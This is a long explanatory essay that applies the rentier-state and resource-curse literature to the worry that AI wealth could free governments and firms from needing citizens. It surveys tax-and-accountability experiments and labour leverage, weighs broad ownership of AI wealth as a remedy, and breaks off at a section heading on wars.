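# Sharing AI wealth to keep governments accountable: the argument from oil states

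## What is the argument, and what do oil states have to do with AI?

Governments and firms need people to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials, and some writers think this need explains much of why they treat people decently. They argue that if artificial intelligence (AI) takes over most human work, the need will disappear and people may be treated worse, as has happened in some countries whose governments rely on oil revenue. Some of these writers conclude that wide ownership of the wealth AI produces would protect democracy as well as people's incomes.

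The comparison with oil comes from political scientists who study the Middle East. Countries tend to become more democratic as they grow richer, and for decades these scholars have asked why the rich oil exporters of the Arab world have not. People writing about AI have borrowed their terms and sometimes use them more loosely.

### Rent and the rentier state

In economics, rent is income above what it takes to keep a resource in use. The resource's owner earns it by controlling something scarce rather than by working or taking a risk. Suppose a barrel of oil costs $10 to pump, including a normal return on the equipment, and sells for $70. The other $60 is rent, and it goes to whoever controls the field. The term is neutral. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, points out that every economy contains some rent and that economists treat it as a price like any other.

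Economists of the early twentieth century used "rentier state" for European countries that lent money to governments elsewhere. Hussein Mahdavy gave the term its present meaning in a 1970 study of Iran. For Mahdavy, as Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, records, a rentier state is one that receives substantial rents from "foreign individuals, concerns or governments". That covers the fees ships pay to pass through the Suez Canal as well as the price of crude oil. Beblawi, in a volume edited with the political economist Giacomo Luciani, then narrowed the definition to four conditions:

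- Rent predominates in the economy. How much is enough is a matter of judgment.
- The rent comes from abroad.
- Only a few people take part in producing the wealth, while the majority distribute it or spend it.
- The government is the main recipient.

Beblawi calls the foreign origin of the money crucial. Landlords who live on domestic rent need a productive class in the same country to earn what they collect, whereas foreign money can support an economy that produces little else. The condition that only a few people generate the money rules out a country that lives on tourism, where most people may work to earn what visitors spend. The condition that the money goes to the government rules out a country that lives on wages sent home by emigrants, since those go to families first. The Arab oil states of the 1980s met all four conditions. Oil supplied more than 90 percent of their budget revenue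 and employed no more than 2 or 3 percent of their workers.

Beblawi concluded from this that citizens with virtually no taxes to pay are "far less demanding in terms of political participation". An oil state's budget lists what the government will spend money on and includes almost nothing about what it will take from people. In Kuwait in the early 1950s, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim set out to give leading families a stake in the new state, and his government bought their land at prices largely unrelated to market value. Luciani drew a general distinction between "productive" states and "allocative" ones, which mainly hand out money.

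Ross later separated two mechanisms that case studies of oil countries had treated as one. The taxation effect is the claim that people who pay little or no tax demand less say in government. The spending effect is the claim that rulers use oil money to buy off such demands. Either could occur without the other, since a ruler might stop taxing people and give them nothing, or keep taxing them and spend the oil money on patronage. In principle, either effect could come from any windfall, meaning money a government receives without taxing its citizens, such as foreign aid.

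### An economic curse and a political one

The term "resource curse" was originally about economic growth. In *Sustaining Development in Mineral Economies* (1993), Auty described how six ore-exporting countries, including Zambia, Peru and Jamaica, fared badly. He emphasized "Dutch disease", in which a mining boom makes farming and manufacturing less competitive and so slows long-run growth. Sachs and Warner, in *The curse of natural resources*, found that countries with great resource wealth tended to grow more slowly than those without. According to Chatham House's *The Resource Curse Revisited* (2015), Auty described the curse in 1994 as a strong tendency and "not an iron law".

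The political resource curse is a different claim, that resource revenue makes governments less democratic or less accountable. Ross complains that writers often conflate the two. They should be kept separate, because several Gulf countries have high incomes and no democracy, and oil can't have affected their politics by keeping them poor. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that some scholars use the political claim to mean that oil makes regimes less democratic, others that it helps existing autocracies last longer, and others that it makes any regime more stable. The difference matters to someone worried about AI in a democracy such as Canada or Germany, because oil could help dictators stay in office without ever having brought down a democracy.

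The political version of the argument is about accountability, which is citizens' ability to find out what those in power do and to reward, punish or replace them for it. Elections, courts, newspapers and strikes all help citizens do this. A government can be generous without being at all accountable. Oman's sultan spent oil money on public services, while Equatorial Guinea's president let most people stay poor, but both ruled as autocrats for decades.

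The argument about AI depends only on the political curse, not the economic one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and one of the people who make the argument, thinks AI might bring growth of 10 to 20 percent a year. Those who expect such growth fear that most people will have no way to insist on a share of it. They are not worried about Dutch disease.

### How the argument carries over to AI

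Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make the comparison with oil most directly. Their April 2025 essay series, *The Intelligence Curse*, gives two reasons why "powerful actors" (states, corporations and bureaucracies with large resources) care about ordinary people. People offer a return on investment, usually through taxes or profits, and they affect whether the powerful stay in power, either by voting or by posing a credible threat to the regime.

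The argument rests mostly on return on investment. A government that taxes a varied economy collects more when its citizens produce more, so schools, roads and honest courts pay for themselves. Silicon Valley firms have similarly given programmers free meals and done their laundry, because a programmer with a scarce skill could easily leave for a competitor. A government that gets its money from oil loses little revenue if the schools are bad.

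Drago and Laine think artificial general intelligence (AGI) would put other governments in the same position. AGI here means AI able to do nearly all economically valuable work at least as well as people. They argue that, like oil, it takes immense capital to develop, a few companies and states are likely to control it, and those who earn rents from it will not need people for revenue. Once AI does people's work, they argue, powerful actors lose their incentive to invest in people. They call this the intelligence curse. They expect it to be stronger than the oil version because oil runs out, which gives an oil government some reason to build up the rest of its economy, and because that government still needs people to run its ministries and staff its security forces.

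Drago and Laine consider the objection that customers will always want humans for some jobs, such as teaching. They reply that parents may want a human teacher, but nobody with money will have a reason to fund the school. This reply is weaker than it looks, because governments already pay for many things that bring in no revenue, such as care for people too old to work, partly because voters would punish them for stopping. Losing the economic return would therefore be enough to close the school only if the parents' votes had also stopped counting. Drago and Laine think AI could protect a government from revolt through surveillance and autonomous drones, but they make that argument about autocracies. They see democracy as probably necessary for escaping the curse.

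*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), published three months before Drago and Laine's essays, gives a fuller account of what states need from citizens. It argues that people keep a state in line with their interests both explicitly, above all by voting, and implicitly, because the state cannot function without their labour, taxes, military service and everyday willingness to obey the law. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the implicit influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen it absent. Competing states needed educated workers and motivated soldiers, which pushed them to build schools and extend political rights. Staffing the army and police with citizens also restrains a government, because it cannot treat its soldiers' families too badly and an individual soldier can refuse to shoot.

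Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as a real example of what happens when taxation, one of these ties between a government and its citizens, weakens. AI could weaken the others at the same time, without anyone planning it. Elections might go on as before while officials rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them, and while ignoring voters gradually has fewer consequences.

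In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the history of class conflict, though he doesn't make the oil comparison and labels his scenario a tail risk. He argues that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because riots and strikes threatened their safety and their factories. Even a feudal lord needed peasants to grow his food, but an owner of capable robots would depend on no one. Elites would then have no incentive to pay for a universal basic income, the regular payment to everyone that many people assume will follow mass automation. Carvalho adds that AI would make unrest easier to ignore and also rarer, partly through surveillance and partly by giving people virtual worlds more attractive than politics.

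These writers disagree about whether AI money would reach the government first, as oil money does in an oil state, and this affects how much oil states can teach us about AI. Drago and Laine expect something similar to happen through corporate taxes. In 2022, these taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Oil brings in about 30 percent of the Norwegian government's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's, and Drago and Laine would take a shift towards figures like those as a sign that the curse had set in. Carvalho expects the government to be short of money. Income tax would collapse just as millions of people needed support, and AI companies could book their profits in tax havens. A rich family might even use its car factory to make robots for its own estate, which would then grow the family's food and cotton without any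 sales to tax. The government would have to make a deal with the AI companies to pay for its core functions, which would give them considerable power over how it spends the money.

These are separate dangers. A government with plenty of AI money might stop listening to citizens because it no longer needs them, as in the argument from oil states, while one that depends on terms set by a few companies might stop listening because it has to please those companies instead. Amodei, in an essay of January 2026, is closer to the second concern. He writes that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the idea that the economy cannot run without the population as a whole, and that if this leverage disappears, the social contract may stop working. He worries about a small group rich enough to control government policy. John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2 percent of American GDP, or about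 $600 billion today, and Amodei notes that Elon Musk, at roughly $700 billion, has already passed it. The warning is striking because Amodei heads a company that stands to gain from the concentration he describes, but it adds little evidence, because he states the backstop in a sentence and leaves others to argue for it.

Writers on AI also use the term "rentier state" more loosely than Beblawi did. Drago and Laine list Norway as one, beside Saudi Arabia and Oman, but it probably doesn't meet Beblawi's conditions, since most of its government's revenue comes from sources other than oil. In the mid-1990s, by Ross's count, fuel exports were worth 13 percent of Norway's GDP, compared with 34 percent in Saudi Arabia and 46 percent in Kuwait. A country can evidently collect a great deal of rent and still need its taxpayers, so the size of AI revenue relative to other revenue matters a lot.

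### The argument in four premises

Put together, and with the proposed remedy added, the argument looks like this:

1. Rulers respond to citizens because they depend on them.
2. Revenue that does not depend on citizens weakens this responsiveness.
3. AI would supply such revenue, and it would also replace workers, soldiers and officials.
4. Broad ownership of AI wealth would restore the leverage that citizens had lost.

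Broad ownership means that most citizens hold claims on AI wealth in their own names, rather than receiving payments that the state can change.

The first two premises are about the past and present, and political scientists can test them. The record of oil states is mostly evidence about the second. It is less useful for testing the first, because even the purest oil states still hire human soldiers and clerks. The first premise is also ambiguous about whether rulers' dependence on ordinary people was necessary only for winning schools, welfare and the vote, or is also necessary for keeping them. The history in Kulveit and colleagues and in Carvalho is mostly about how people won them. Perhaps that dependence is no longer needed to keep them, now that constitutions, parties and habits have developed around them. If so, premise 1 is true of the past but a poor guide to what happens when the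 dependence ends.

Premise 3 forecasts both that AI will supply a large share of public revenue and that it will replace soldiers and civil servants. The first could happen without the second. A government that relied on AI for revenue but still needed people to staff the army and the civil service would resemble an oil state, so the evidence from oil states would be useful. If AI also replaced those people, there would be no close precedent, and the oil evidence would probably understate the problem.

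### Why ownership does not follow

If the first three premises are true, citizens lose leverage, but owning property would not necessarily restore it. Workers have leverage because they can stop working. When miners strike, the government starts losing coal and tax revenue that day. Someone who draws a dividend from a data centre has nothing comparable to withhold, since the machines run whether or not the shareholder approves.

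A little algebra makes the gap easier to see. Let $S$ be what a ruler would gain by seizing the citizens' share of AI income. Let $W$ be what the ruler would lose if citizens reacted by working less or hiding what they earn, $R$ the cost of putting down protests, and $V$ the expected cost of losing office through elections or the courts. A ruler who cares only about money and office leaves the share alone as long as

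$$S < W + R + V.$$

If AI does the work, $W$ falls towards zero. If AI also does the policing, $R$ falls too. Broad ownership by itself makes $S$ larger, because citizens now hold something worth taking. It protects them only if it also raises $R$ or $V$, and nothing in premises 1 to 3 shows that it would.

Premise 4 therefore needs more support. People with an independent income could perhaps pay for lawyers, newspapers and opposition parties. Tens of millions of shareholders might vote as a bloc against any government that interfered with their shares. Or the shares might carry control rights (the power to decide how an AI company runs) as well as cash-flow rights (a claim to part of its income). All of these are possible, but each is a separate empirical claim.

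The Gulf's experience is also a small warning that when governments hand out shares, broad ownership can narrow quickly if people are free to sell. During Kuwait's stock market boom, Beblawi reports, the government set aside a certain number of shares in new public companies for every citizen. A brisk trade followed, as people who did not want the shares sold their rights to others, using their citizenship certificates as proof of entitlement.

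Not everyone who accepts the diagnosis accepts this remedy. Amodei favours progressive taxation and a revival of philanthropy. Carvalho puts competition policy first and suggests filling some seats in the legislature by lot. Drago and Laine call for strong institutions and an economy that keeps people at its centre. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution through the state would give the state economic leverage over its citizens.

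### A safeguard or a benefit?

Much of the disagreement over remedies comes from confusing two aims. Welfare policy can be judged by whether people have enough to live on, but a political safeguard has to be judged by whether citizens can still defend their share when rulers would rather take it.

In three hypothetical countries, every adult gets $1,000 a month from AI wealth. In the first, the president grants the money by decree. In the second, it is a dividend on shares that citizens hold in their own names. In the third, it is a state payment that the constitution guarantees. Independent courts enforce the guarantee, and governments that have tried to cut the payment have lost elections. The three are identical as welfare policy, but the first is worthless as a safeguard, and the third may well be a better safeguard than the second. Holding shares in their own names gives citizens some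 protection, but a government can tax, dilute or nationalise those shares if no court or electorate stops it.

While rulers are willing to pay, no one can tell a safe arrangement from an unsafe one, because the money arrives either way. The difference shows when a government tries to take the payments back, either because it is short of money or because it feels sure enough of its police.

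## Does paying taxes make people hold their government to account?

Taxes are the most obvious way governments depend on their citizens, and the one political scientists have studied longest. If premise 1 is right, taxpayers should get a more accountable government for their money, as well as services. This requires people who pay taxes to demand more of their government than people who don't, and the government to concede. The older theories mostly explain why a government would concede, while most of the experiments of the past fifteen years test whether taxpayers demand more.

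### Bargaining with people who can leave

In *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, Bates and Lien (1985) modelled the rise of parliaments in Western Europe as a bargain over revenue. If a king tries to take money by force, merchants can ship their silver abroad, bury it or stop trading, so he collects less than he hoped for. He may do better by offering them some influence over policy if they stay and pay. The easier the wealth is to move, the better the terms its owners can get, because they can use the market to "defect", as Bates and Lien put it, from the state that taxes them.

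A much simpler version than their own model is enough to show the logic. Suppose a ruler taxes wealth $B$ at a rate $t$, and the owners will move or hide a fraction $m$ of it unless they get a say in policy. Giving them a say costs the ruler $c$, perhaps because they will veto a war. Without the concession the ruler collects $t(1-m)B$, and with it $tB$. Conceding pays if

$$tmB > c.$$

At a tax rate of 10 percent, a merchant who could hide 800 of his 1,000 gold coins could withhold 80 coins in tax, so he can hold out for a concession that costs the ruler up to that much. A landowner whose estate is worth the same but who could hide only a tenth of it can get a concession worth at most 10 coins. Labourers with nothing to tax get no concession, even if there are a million of them, because they have no tax to withhold.

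This theory explains how people with property won a say in government, but it can't explain why governments later gave the vote to people who owned nothing. Bates and Lien say it accounts for the limits of democracy as well as its origins, since it shows how particular parts of the private sector gain control over policy.

If AI took over most paid work, most people would have little left worth taxing, and their $B$ would fall towards zero. The owners of AI companies would have a great deal worth taxing and, if Carvalho is right about tax havens, could move much of it abroad. Any concessions from the government would therefore go to them.

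But this bargain may not be what keeps rich democracies responsive today. Employers usually deduct income tax before paying wages and report the wages to the tax office, so employees can withhold very little unless they emigrate or work less. If the threat to withhold taxes were the main source of political influence, plumbers who take cash would have more influence than nurses. Nurses presumably get most of their influence in other ways, such as voting and striking.

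### Parliaments, and revolts that led nowhere

Kings in early modern Europe had traditionally lived on land rents, the sale of offices and the profits of minting coins. These stopped being enough as wars became more expensive. Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020) summarizes historians' view that rulers then began demanding taxes from many more of their subjects, who resisted until they got concessions. The taxes that could raise substantially more money, on trade, goods and fixed property, also needed consent.

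England fits this account best. Magna Carta came out of disputes over King John's taxes. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament secured its control over taxation and then granted the crown much more money than earlier kings had raised. The economic historians Douglass North and Barry Weingast treat this as an exchange in which taxpayers paid more because they had a greater say.

France is the other country on which Ross says scholars based the taxation effect, but it fits less neatly. French kings exempted most nobles from the main direct tax, sold offices to the rich and taxed the peasants heavily. They did so without summoning the Estates General, the national assembly, between 1614 and 1789. Louis XVI had to call it only when the crown ran out of credit, and the revolution followed. The kings had arguably bought off the people with the most to withhold, which is roughly what the bargaining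 model would predict. Even so, 175 years is a long time for taxation to produce representation, and most of the people paying had no say during that time.

Michael Herb, a political scientist who works on the Gulf monarchies, thinks this mechanism worked in the past but no longer does. As *Public Resources and Accountability* (Alvarado, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) summarizes his argument, medieval and early modern assemblies had power over the king because they had a direct role in administering taxes and their members could negotiate as a group. Modern taxpayers deal with the tax office individually. The political scientist Deborah Boucoyannis has challenged the whole idea of a contract between rulers and taxpayers, because taxation involves so much coercion.

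John Waterbury, another specialist on the Middle East, objected that people in the region had paid taxes for centuries without getting parliaments. Harsh taxes had provoked revolts, especially in the countryside, but Waterbury found "no translation of tax burden into pressures for democratization". He also saw little evidence that taxpayers had asked governments to account for the money.

A defender of Bates and Lien could answer that peasants can't move their fields, so they could only pay or rebel, and a ruler who could crush a rebellion had no need to bargain. That may be true, but the defender would be conceding most of Waterbury's argument, because taxes would then lead to representation only where taxpayers already had some other source of strength.

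Some evidence from the region does fit the taxation effect. Jill Crystal found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants, and Laurie Brand found that pressure for representation in Jordan grew after foreign aid and money from workers abroad fell in the 1980s. But these are case studies of countries where a lot was changing at once, and in Jordan the loss of income could have angered people whatever happened to their taxes.

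### Money that feels like one's own

The other main explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than failing to gain something of equal value. This explanation doesn't require taxpayers to have any bargaining power. The political scientist Lucy Martin has applied it to taxes, arguing that people will mind more if an official steals $100 of tax money, which they once held, than $100 of oil money, which they never did.

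Suppose people weigh losses twice as heavily as missed gains. Then the theft of $100 in tax feels as bad as missing out on $200. If punishing the official takes effort that a citizen values at $150, she will do it over $100 of stolen tax money but not over $100 of stolen oil money. Anger over the loss helps explain why people protest even though one person's effort almost never gets the money back, since an angry person may want to punish the thief anyway.

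Under the bargaining theory, the people who become active should be those who can still refuse to pay, whereas under loss aversion they should be those who have paid and felt the loss, even if they had no choice. If loss aversion is the cause, a tax that people don't notice should also have little effect on their anger.

An online experiment by the economist Ingrid Hoem Sjursen supports the psychological account, but only under certain conditions. Alvarado and colleagues report that taxation made participants more willing to punish a leader who had invested the money unfairly, but only when they had both earned the money and had it in their possession before it was taxed. In later work, Ross argues that people care about the price of government, meaning what they pay compared with what they get, so a high tax that buys good services needn't provoke anyone.

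### What happened when researchers tried it

Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, ran one of the first field experiments on these ideas in Blora, a poor farming district on Java that has oil and gas. Canvassers visited 1,863 adults in 93 villages in the months before a local election in 2010. Everyone earned a little money for taking part and laid it out on a board to show how they would spend it. Paler included this exercise partly to make the money feel like theirs.

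People in the tax group received 14,000 rupiah, about $1.40, and then had to hand back 4,000 as a pretend tax to the district. People in the windfall group received 10,000 rupiah and kept it all, so both groups ended up with the same amount. The canvasser told the tax group about the share of the district's budget that came from taxes, and told the windfall group about the share that came from central government and natural resources.

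The tax treatment raised the share of people willing to monitor the budget by 5 percentage points. Paler also gave everyone a postcard on which they could express satisfaction with the district government or ask it to do a better job. To send it, they had to walk about ten minutes to a mailbox. The share who used the postcard to complain was 6 points higher in the tax group. But the tax group didn't return more postcards overall, and its members were no keener on other kinds of political activity.

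Half the participants in each group also learned how the district spent its money. About 30 percent of the budget went directly on programmes and services for citizens, much less than most people had thought. Learning this raised the share who felt the government was doing worse than they had believed by 44 percentage points, about equally in both groups. Among people who had the information, taxpayers and windfall recipients no longer differed in monitoring or complaining. The bargaining theory suggests that people should feel more powerful when the government relies more on taxes, but Paler looked for signs of this and found none.

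A pretend tax on money that someone received minutes earlier is a weak imitation of a real tax. More than nine in ten of the households had paid some real tax in the previous year, so the windfall group were mostly taxpayers. Both facts probably make the effect look smaller than it would be between a taxed population and an untaxed one. The statistics seem sound. Loomas and colleagues reran Paler's data and code in 2022 and reproduced seven of eight claims, although FORRT's entry on *Keeping the Public Purse* in an online atlas of replications lists the attempt as failed. Rerunning the code doesn't test whether the result would hold in another district.

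Weigel studied a real tax. In 2015 the Democratic Republic of Congo split up its provinces, and the provincial government in Kananga, a city of about a million people, lost a diamond-rich territory and 40 percent of its revenue. The governor turned to a property tax that almost nobody had ever paid. This is close to the resource curse in reverse, since a government that lost mineral revenue had to raise money from its citizens.

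Weigel and the government randomly selected 253 of the city's 431 neighbourhoods, and the province sent collectors door to door in those first. Collectors registered each property, wrote a tax number on the wall or door and asked for payment. Most owners owed about $2 a year, roughly a day's income for the median household. The share who paid rose from 0.1 percent to 11.6 percent.

Violence kept the survey team out of one part of the city, which left 356 neighbourhoods in the final comparison. Weigel couldn't study voting because the government had cancelled elections, so he recorded who went to town hall meetings with provincial officials and who took an anonymous evaluation of the government to a locked box in the city centre. In the untaxed neighbourhoods, 16 percent of the people in his sample did at least one of these things. The share was 5 percentage points higher in the taxed neighbourhoods,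 give or take about 3. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in motorcycle taxi fares and lost time. Tax collectors had visited between four and thirteen months earlier, and Weigel found no sign that the effect faded over that period.

People who had paid were no more likely to take part than people who hadn't. This counts against loss aversion as the explanation, since loss aversion applies to people who have actually lost something. Payers were also richer and viewed the government more favourably, and such differences could hide an effect of paying. To address this, Weigel used the random assignment of collectors and their bonuses, which affected who paid for reasons unrelated to the household, and still found no link between paying and taking part. People on the register were more likely to take part, particularly those who had registered but not paid.

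Weigel thinks bargaining explains this best. In most comments at the meetings, people demanded public works or more inclusive politics in return for future payment. One person complained that erosion was threatening the neighbourhood while the government did nothing, and asked "so why should we pay?" But people who had already paid also came, and they could no longer threaten to withhold that year's tax. Some residents may have learned from the collector's visit that the provincial government was more capable than they had thought, and so more worth petitioning. People in taxed neighbourhoods did come to believe that it had more revenue and wasted less of it.

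Weigel measured demand for accountability. Nobody in Kananga could vote the governor out, and we can't tell from his experiment whether the people who turned up got their erosion fixed.

The result hardest to reconcile with the view that paying taxes makes people hold their government to account comes from an experiment in Ghana and Uganda. *On Revenues and Accountability* (De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues, 2018) described the experiment, which the team then published in a journal as *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes* (2019). Interviewers told people that their government would soon receive a large sum from oil, foreign aid or taxes on wages and purchases, with the source chosen at random and the amount kept the same. A fourth group heard that foreign governments would give the money to non-governmental organizations (NGOs) instead. People could then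 sign a petition for an independent agency to track the money, text their member of parliament and donate some of their payment for the interview to a watchdog group.

The sample was large, with 3,186 Ugandans and 3,566 Ghanaians. The Ghanaian figure comes from *Erratum* (de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues, 2019), which corrected several numbers after a software error but left the conclusions unchanged. In Ghana, 61 percent signed the petition, openly or anonymously, and in Uganda 57.8 percent did. About half of the participants donated. But they were no more likely to act over taxes than over oil or aid, and they did not think tax money would be harder for officials to steal. The researchers also found no consistent difference among taxpayers, opposition supporters, people who distrusted the president or people living near the oil.

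They also interviewed 500 current and former members of parliament, who saw no real difference between the sources of money. Politicians should have noticed if voters watched tax money more closely. *Foreign Aid, Oil Revenues, and Political Accountability*, which reports six experiments in the same two countries, likewise finds no difference between aid and oil.

### Why the results differ

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments made different comparisons. In Kananga, Weigel compared people whom the state had just tried to tax with people it had left alone, not tax money with diamond money. In Ghana and Uganda, everyone heard about a large sum of public money, and only its source varied. Both results could easily be true of the same person. A woman in Kananga might go to a meeting because a tax collector had come to her door, and still be as angry about stolen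 diamond money as about stolen taxes.

The taxes also differed in how visible they were. Paler's participants handed over banknotes, and Weigel's had a stranger write a number on their house. The Ghanaians and Ugandans heard a sentence about taxes that everyone would pay, and most people in those countries pay mainly through value-added tax (VAT), which is included in the price of what they buy. In laboratory experiments in Uganda, De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) found that hidden taxes gave people little sense that the public budget was theirs. They also compared countries and found that the link between taxation and accountability held mainly for direct taxes such as income tax. Indirect taxes make up most tax revenue worldwide, so the classic argument may apply to less than half of it.

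Another possibility is that people in Ghana and Uganda already thought of the oil and aid money as theirs. If so, theft of oil money would feel like a loss, just as theft of taxes does, and an experiment would find no difference between them. Martin, Milner and two colleagues developed this into a theory in *Owning It*. In their experiments in both countries, people who felt more ownership of public money demanded more of those who spent it, whatever its source. The evidence is stronger in the laboratory than outside it. Alvarado and colleagues point out that in the national survey in Uganda, the researchers increased people's sense of ownership, but this had no significant effect on what people in the full sample did. The effect was significant only among people who felt they had little influence over politics.

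Alvarado and colleagues tried to produce the same effect in Peruvian villages that receive a share of mining royalties. They told people about the municipal budget, varied whether it seemed to come from local taxes or from mining, and encouraged some of them to think of the money as their own. This encouragement slightly increased people's sense of ownership of tax money, but only among those who reported paying at least two kinds of tax. It had no effect for mining money. People who felt more ownership said they were more inclined to monitor the municipality, but were no more likely to participate or to punish anyone.

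This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that telling people a windfall belongs to them will give them a sense of ownership over it. This is only one study of one kind of royalty, and a message on a survey visit is much less than a payment or a share certificate. Still, the study involved a real windfall, and the message failed.

The Peruvian study also found that, among people who sent their mayor a message, those who had heard about taxes were more likely to ask for a private benefit than those who had heard about mining. Researchers normally count any demand on a politician as accountability. That would include someone demanding a job for a relative because they paid taxes, but a government that grants such a demand is not serving the public any better.

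Finally, a single sentence in an interview might be too weak to change how anyone behaves. De la Cuesta and colleagues answer that most participants could recall the source of the money much later in the interview, and that Ugandans did act differently when the money was going to NGOs. This shows that people were listening, but it can't show what years of paying tax would do to them. Wilson Prichard, who has studied tax bargaining in Africa, describes its effects as "frequently indirect, long-term and difficult to observe". If he is right, an experiment that lasts only one interview would miss most of them.

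### What local governments do with the money

A government could treat tax money more carefully than a windfall even if its citizens didn't distinguish between the two. To test whether governments do this, economists have compared local governments within one country, which share a constitution and national politics but get their money from different sources.

Much of this work is on Latin America. Lucie Gadenne, studying Brazilian municipalities, and Luis Martínez, studying Colombian ones, both found that more local tax revenue led to more public goods, such as schools. Martínez found no such increase when the money came from oil royalties. Alvarado and colleagues reviewed these papers along with two on Brazilian oil towns, and concluded that windfalls in some Latin American countries have increased corruption and patronage without improving public services.

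That is stronger support for the idea that taxes matter than most of the experiments provide, and it concerns what governments did instead of what people told an interviewer, but it doesn't show why governments did it. Fernanda Brollo and colleagues, who study federal transfers to Brazilian municipalities, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on taxpayers' feelings. When a large transfer arrives, a mayor can steal more and still provide enough to satisfy voters who don't know how much there was. Dishonest incumbents are then re-elected more easily, and the chance to steal more attracts more dishonest candidates. On this account, the harm arises because voters can't see the size of the budget, so a windfall whose size everyone knew would do much less harm.

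The instability of oil revenue may also explain some of the difference. Royalties rise and fall with the price of oil, while property tax comes in steadily, and a sensible mayor won't hire teachers with money that may be gone in two years. A town might therefore build fewer schools with royalties than with taxes even if its mayor were honest. This can't explain the extra corruption, but it means that poor services alone don't show that a government is unaccountable. Nobody knows whether AI revenue would be steadier than oil revenue.

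Windfalls don't always lead to lower taxes, although the taxation effect assumes they do. *Resource Windfalls and Local Government Behavior* compares neighbouring Indonesian districts before and after a 1999 reform that gave some of them a share of natural resource revenue. The districts that received it spent more and left local taxes unchanged. Indonesian districts had little power to tax, so they had little to cut, and a national government might behave differently. But if a windfall does damage where taxes haven't fallen, lower taxes can't be the cause.

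### Taxes, information or ownership?

Paying taxes seems to matter less than the slogan "no taxation without representation" implies. In Kananga, those who paid were no more active than those who didn't, and in Blora, giving the windfall group a few facts about the budget made them as demanding as the taxpayers. Where taxation did change people's behaviour, the effect was about 5 percentage points. It seems to have arisen largely because a visible tax shows people that the government has money, that it knows who they are, and that some of the money used to be theirs.

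As a substitute for taxation, information has better evidence behind it than a sense of ownership does. A sense of ownership often changes what people say they will do, but outside the laboratory it has rarely led them to do anything that required a sacrifice, and in Peru it was hardest to create for the kind of money where it was needed. Information has had larger effects on opinion, although Paler found that it didn't make people's tolerance depend on where the money came from. The two may also complement each other, since Alvarado and colleagues found that knowing the size of the budget and feeling ownership of it worked better together.

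A government living on AI revenue would not become as accountable as one living on taxes just by publishing its accounts. A government that needs to collect a property tax has to send someone to the door, which unavoidably tells people something about the government. A government with a windfall publishes its accounts only if a law or the electorate makes it do so, or if it chooses to, and it can later stop.

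The people at the meetings in Kananga also had leverage that information alone could not have given them. Most of them had not paid yet, the province was short of money, and they could say so. Premise 1 is about this leverage, but the experiments have barely tested it, because they measure how much citizens ask for and very rarely what they get. English history suggests that it can help people with property a great deal. There is little evidence that rulers gave way to everyone else because they needed those people's taxes, and if ordinary people have had real power over governments, they probably got most of it in other ways.

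## What other power do citizens have over rulers and firms, and would AI remove it?

People who pay no tax can still stop work, refuse to fight, riot, disobey orders or vote. Historians and political scientists have linked each of these to concessions that ordinary people won in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Some of these powers work only while rulers or employers need people, and AI threatens those most directly.

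### Stopping work

The damage a strike does depends less on how much the strikers produce than on how many other people need it. Mitchell (2009) makes this argument about coal in *Carbon democracy*. By the end of the nineteenth century, industrial countries moved huge amounts of energy from a few mining districts along railways and canals to ports, factories and power stations. The junctions needed large numbers of workers, who could cut off the supply. Miners were also unusually independent. They typically worked in pairs in their own chamber underground, decided where to cut, and rarely saw a manager. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average worker in a major industry.

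After waves of coal strikes in 1889, Kaiser Wilhelm II dropped Bismarck's hard line on labour and backed reforms. The next spring, about 260,000 people stopped work in the coal mines of England and Wales. Mitchell argues that the labour movement's power to shut down a country's energy supply helped push factory owners and their political allies to accept the welfare state and universal suffrage, and that these concessions weakened the movement somewhat.

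Oil workers had less bargaining power than coal miners. Underground pressure brings oil to the surface, so it takes fewer people to produce the same energy, and they work in the open where managers can watch them. Pipelines replaced railway workers. Tankers could change destination at sea, so a company could replace oil lost to a strike in one country with oil from another. Iraqi oil workers found a weak point in 1948, when they shut down a pumping station that supplied fuel to the other stations on the line. After two weeks, the company surrounded them with machine guns and armoured cars and cut off their food. They set out to march 250 kilometres to Baghdad, but the police trapped them on the way.

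This is a better explanation of why some strikes frightened governments than of why countries became democracies. Britain gave the vote to many working men in 1867 and 1884, before the great coal strikes. Coal could also strengthen mine owners. *Company Towns* (Elder 2025) presents evidence that the coal industry held back the growth of local government in the parts of the eastern United States where it dominated.

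AI could weaken strikes long before it takes people's jobs. Suppose 500 dockers earn $200 a day each, a total of $100,000 a day, and the port loses $1 million for every day they strike. If nobody else can do the work, the owners would pay up to $1 million a day to end the strike. Now suppose the owners can rent AI-run cranes for $150,000 a day. The dockers are still cheaper, so they keep their jobs, but a strike now costs the owners only the extra $50,000 a day. The dockers have therefore lost 95 percent of their leverage. Holmes makes the general point in *The AI curse* that AI can upset the democratic bargain just by making elites less dependent on ordinary people, even if it doesn't make those people useless.

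Some workers would keep their leverage, perhaps the technicians at power stations that supply data centres. Like the merchants who bargained with kings, they would have good reason to look after themselves and little reason to bargain for anyone else. The power to stop an economy might even pass to the AI companies. Carvalho suggests that if a few firms supplied most of a country's cognitive labour, they could cut the country off, which would be equivalent to a national strike.

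### Fighting wars

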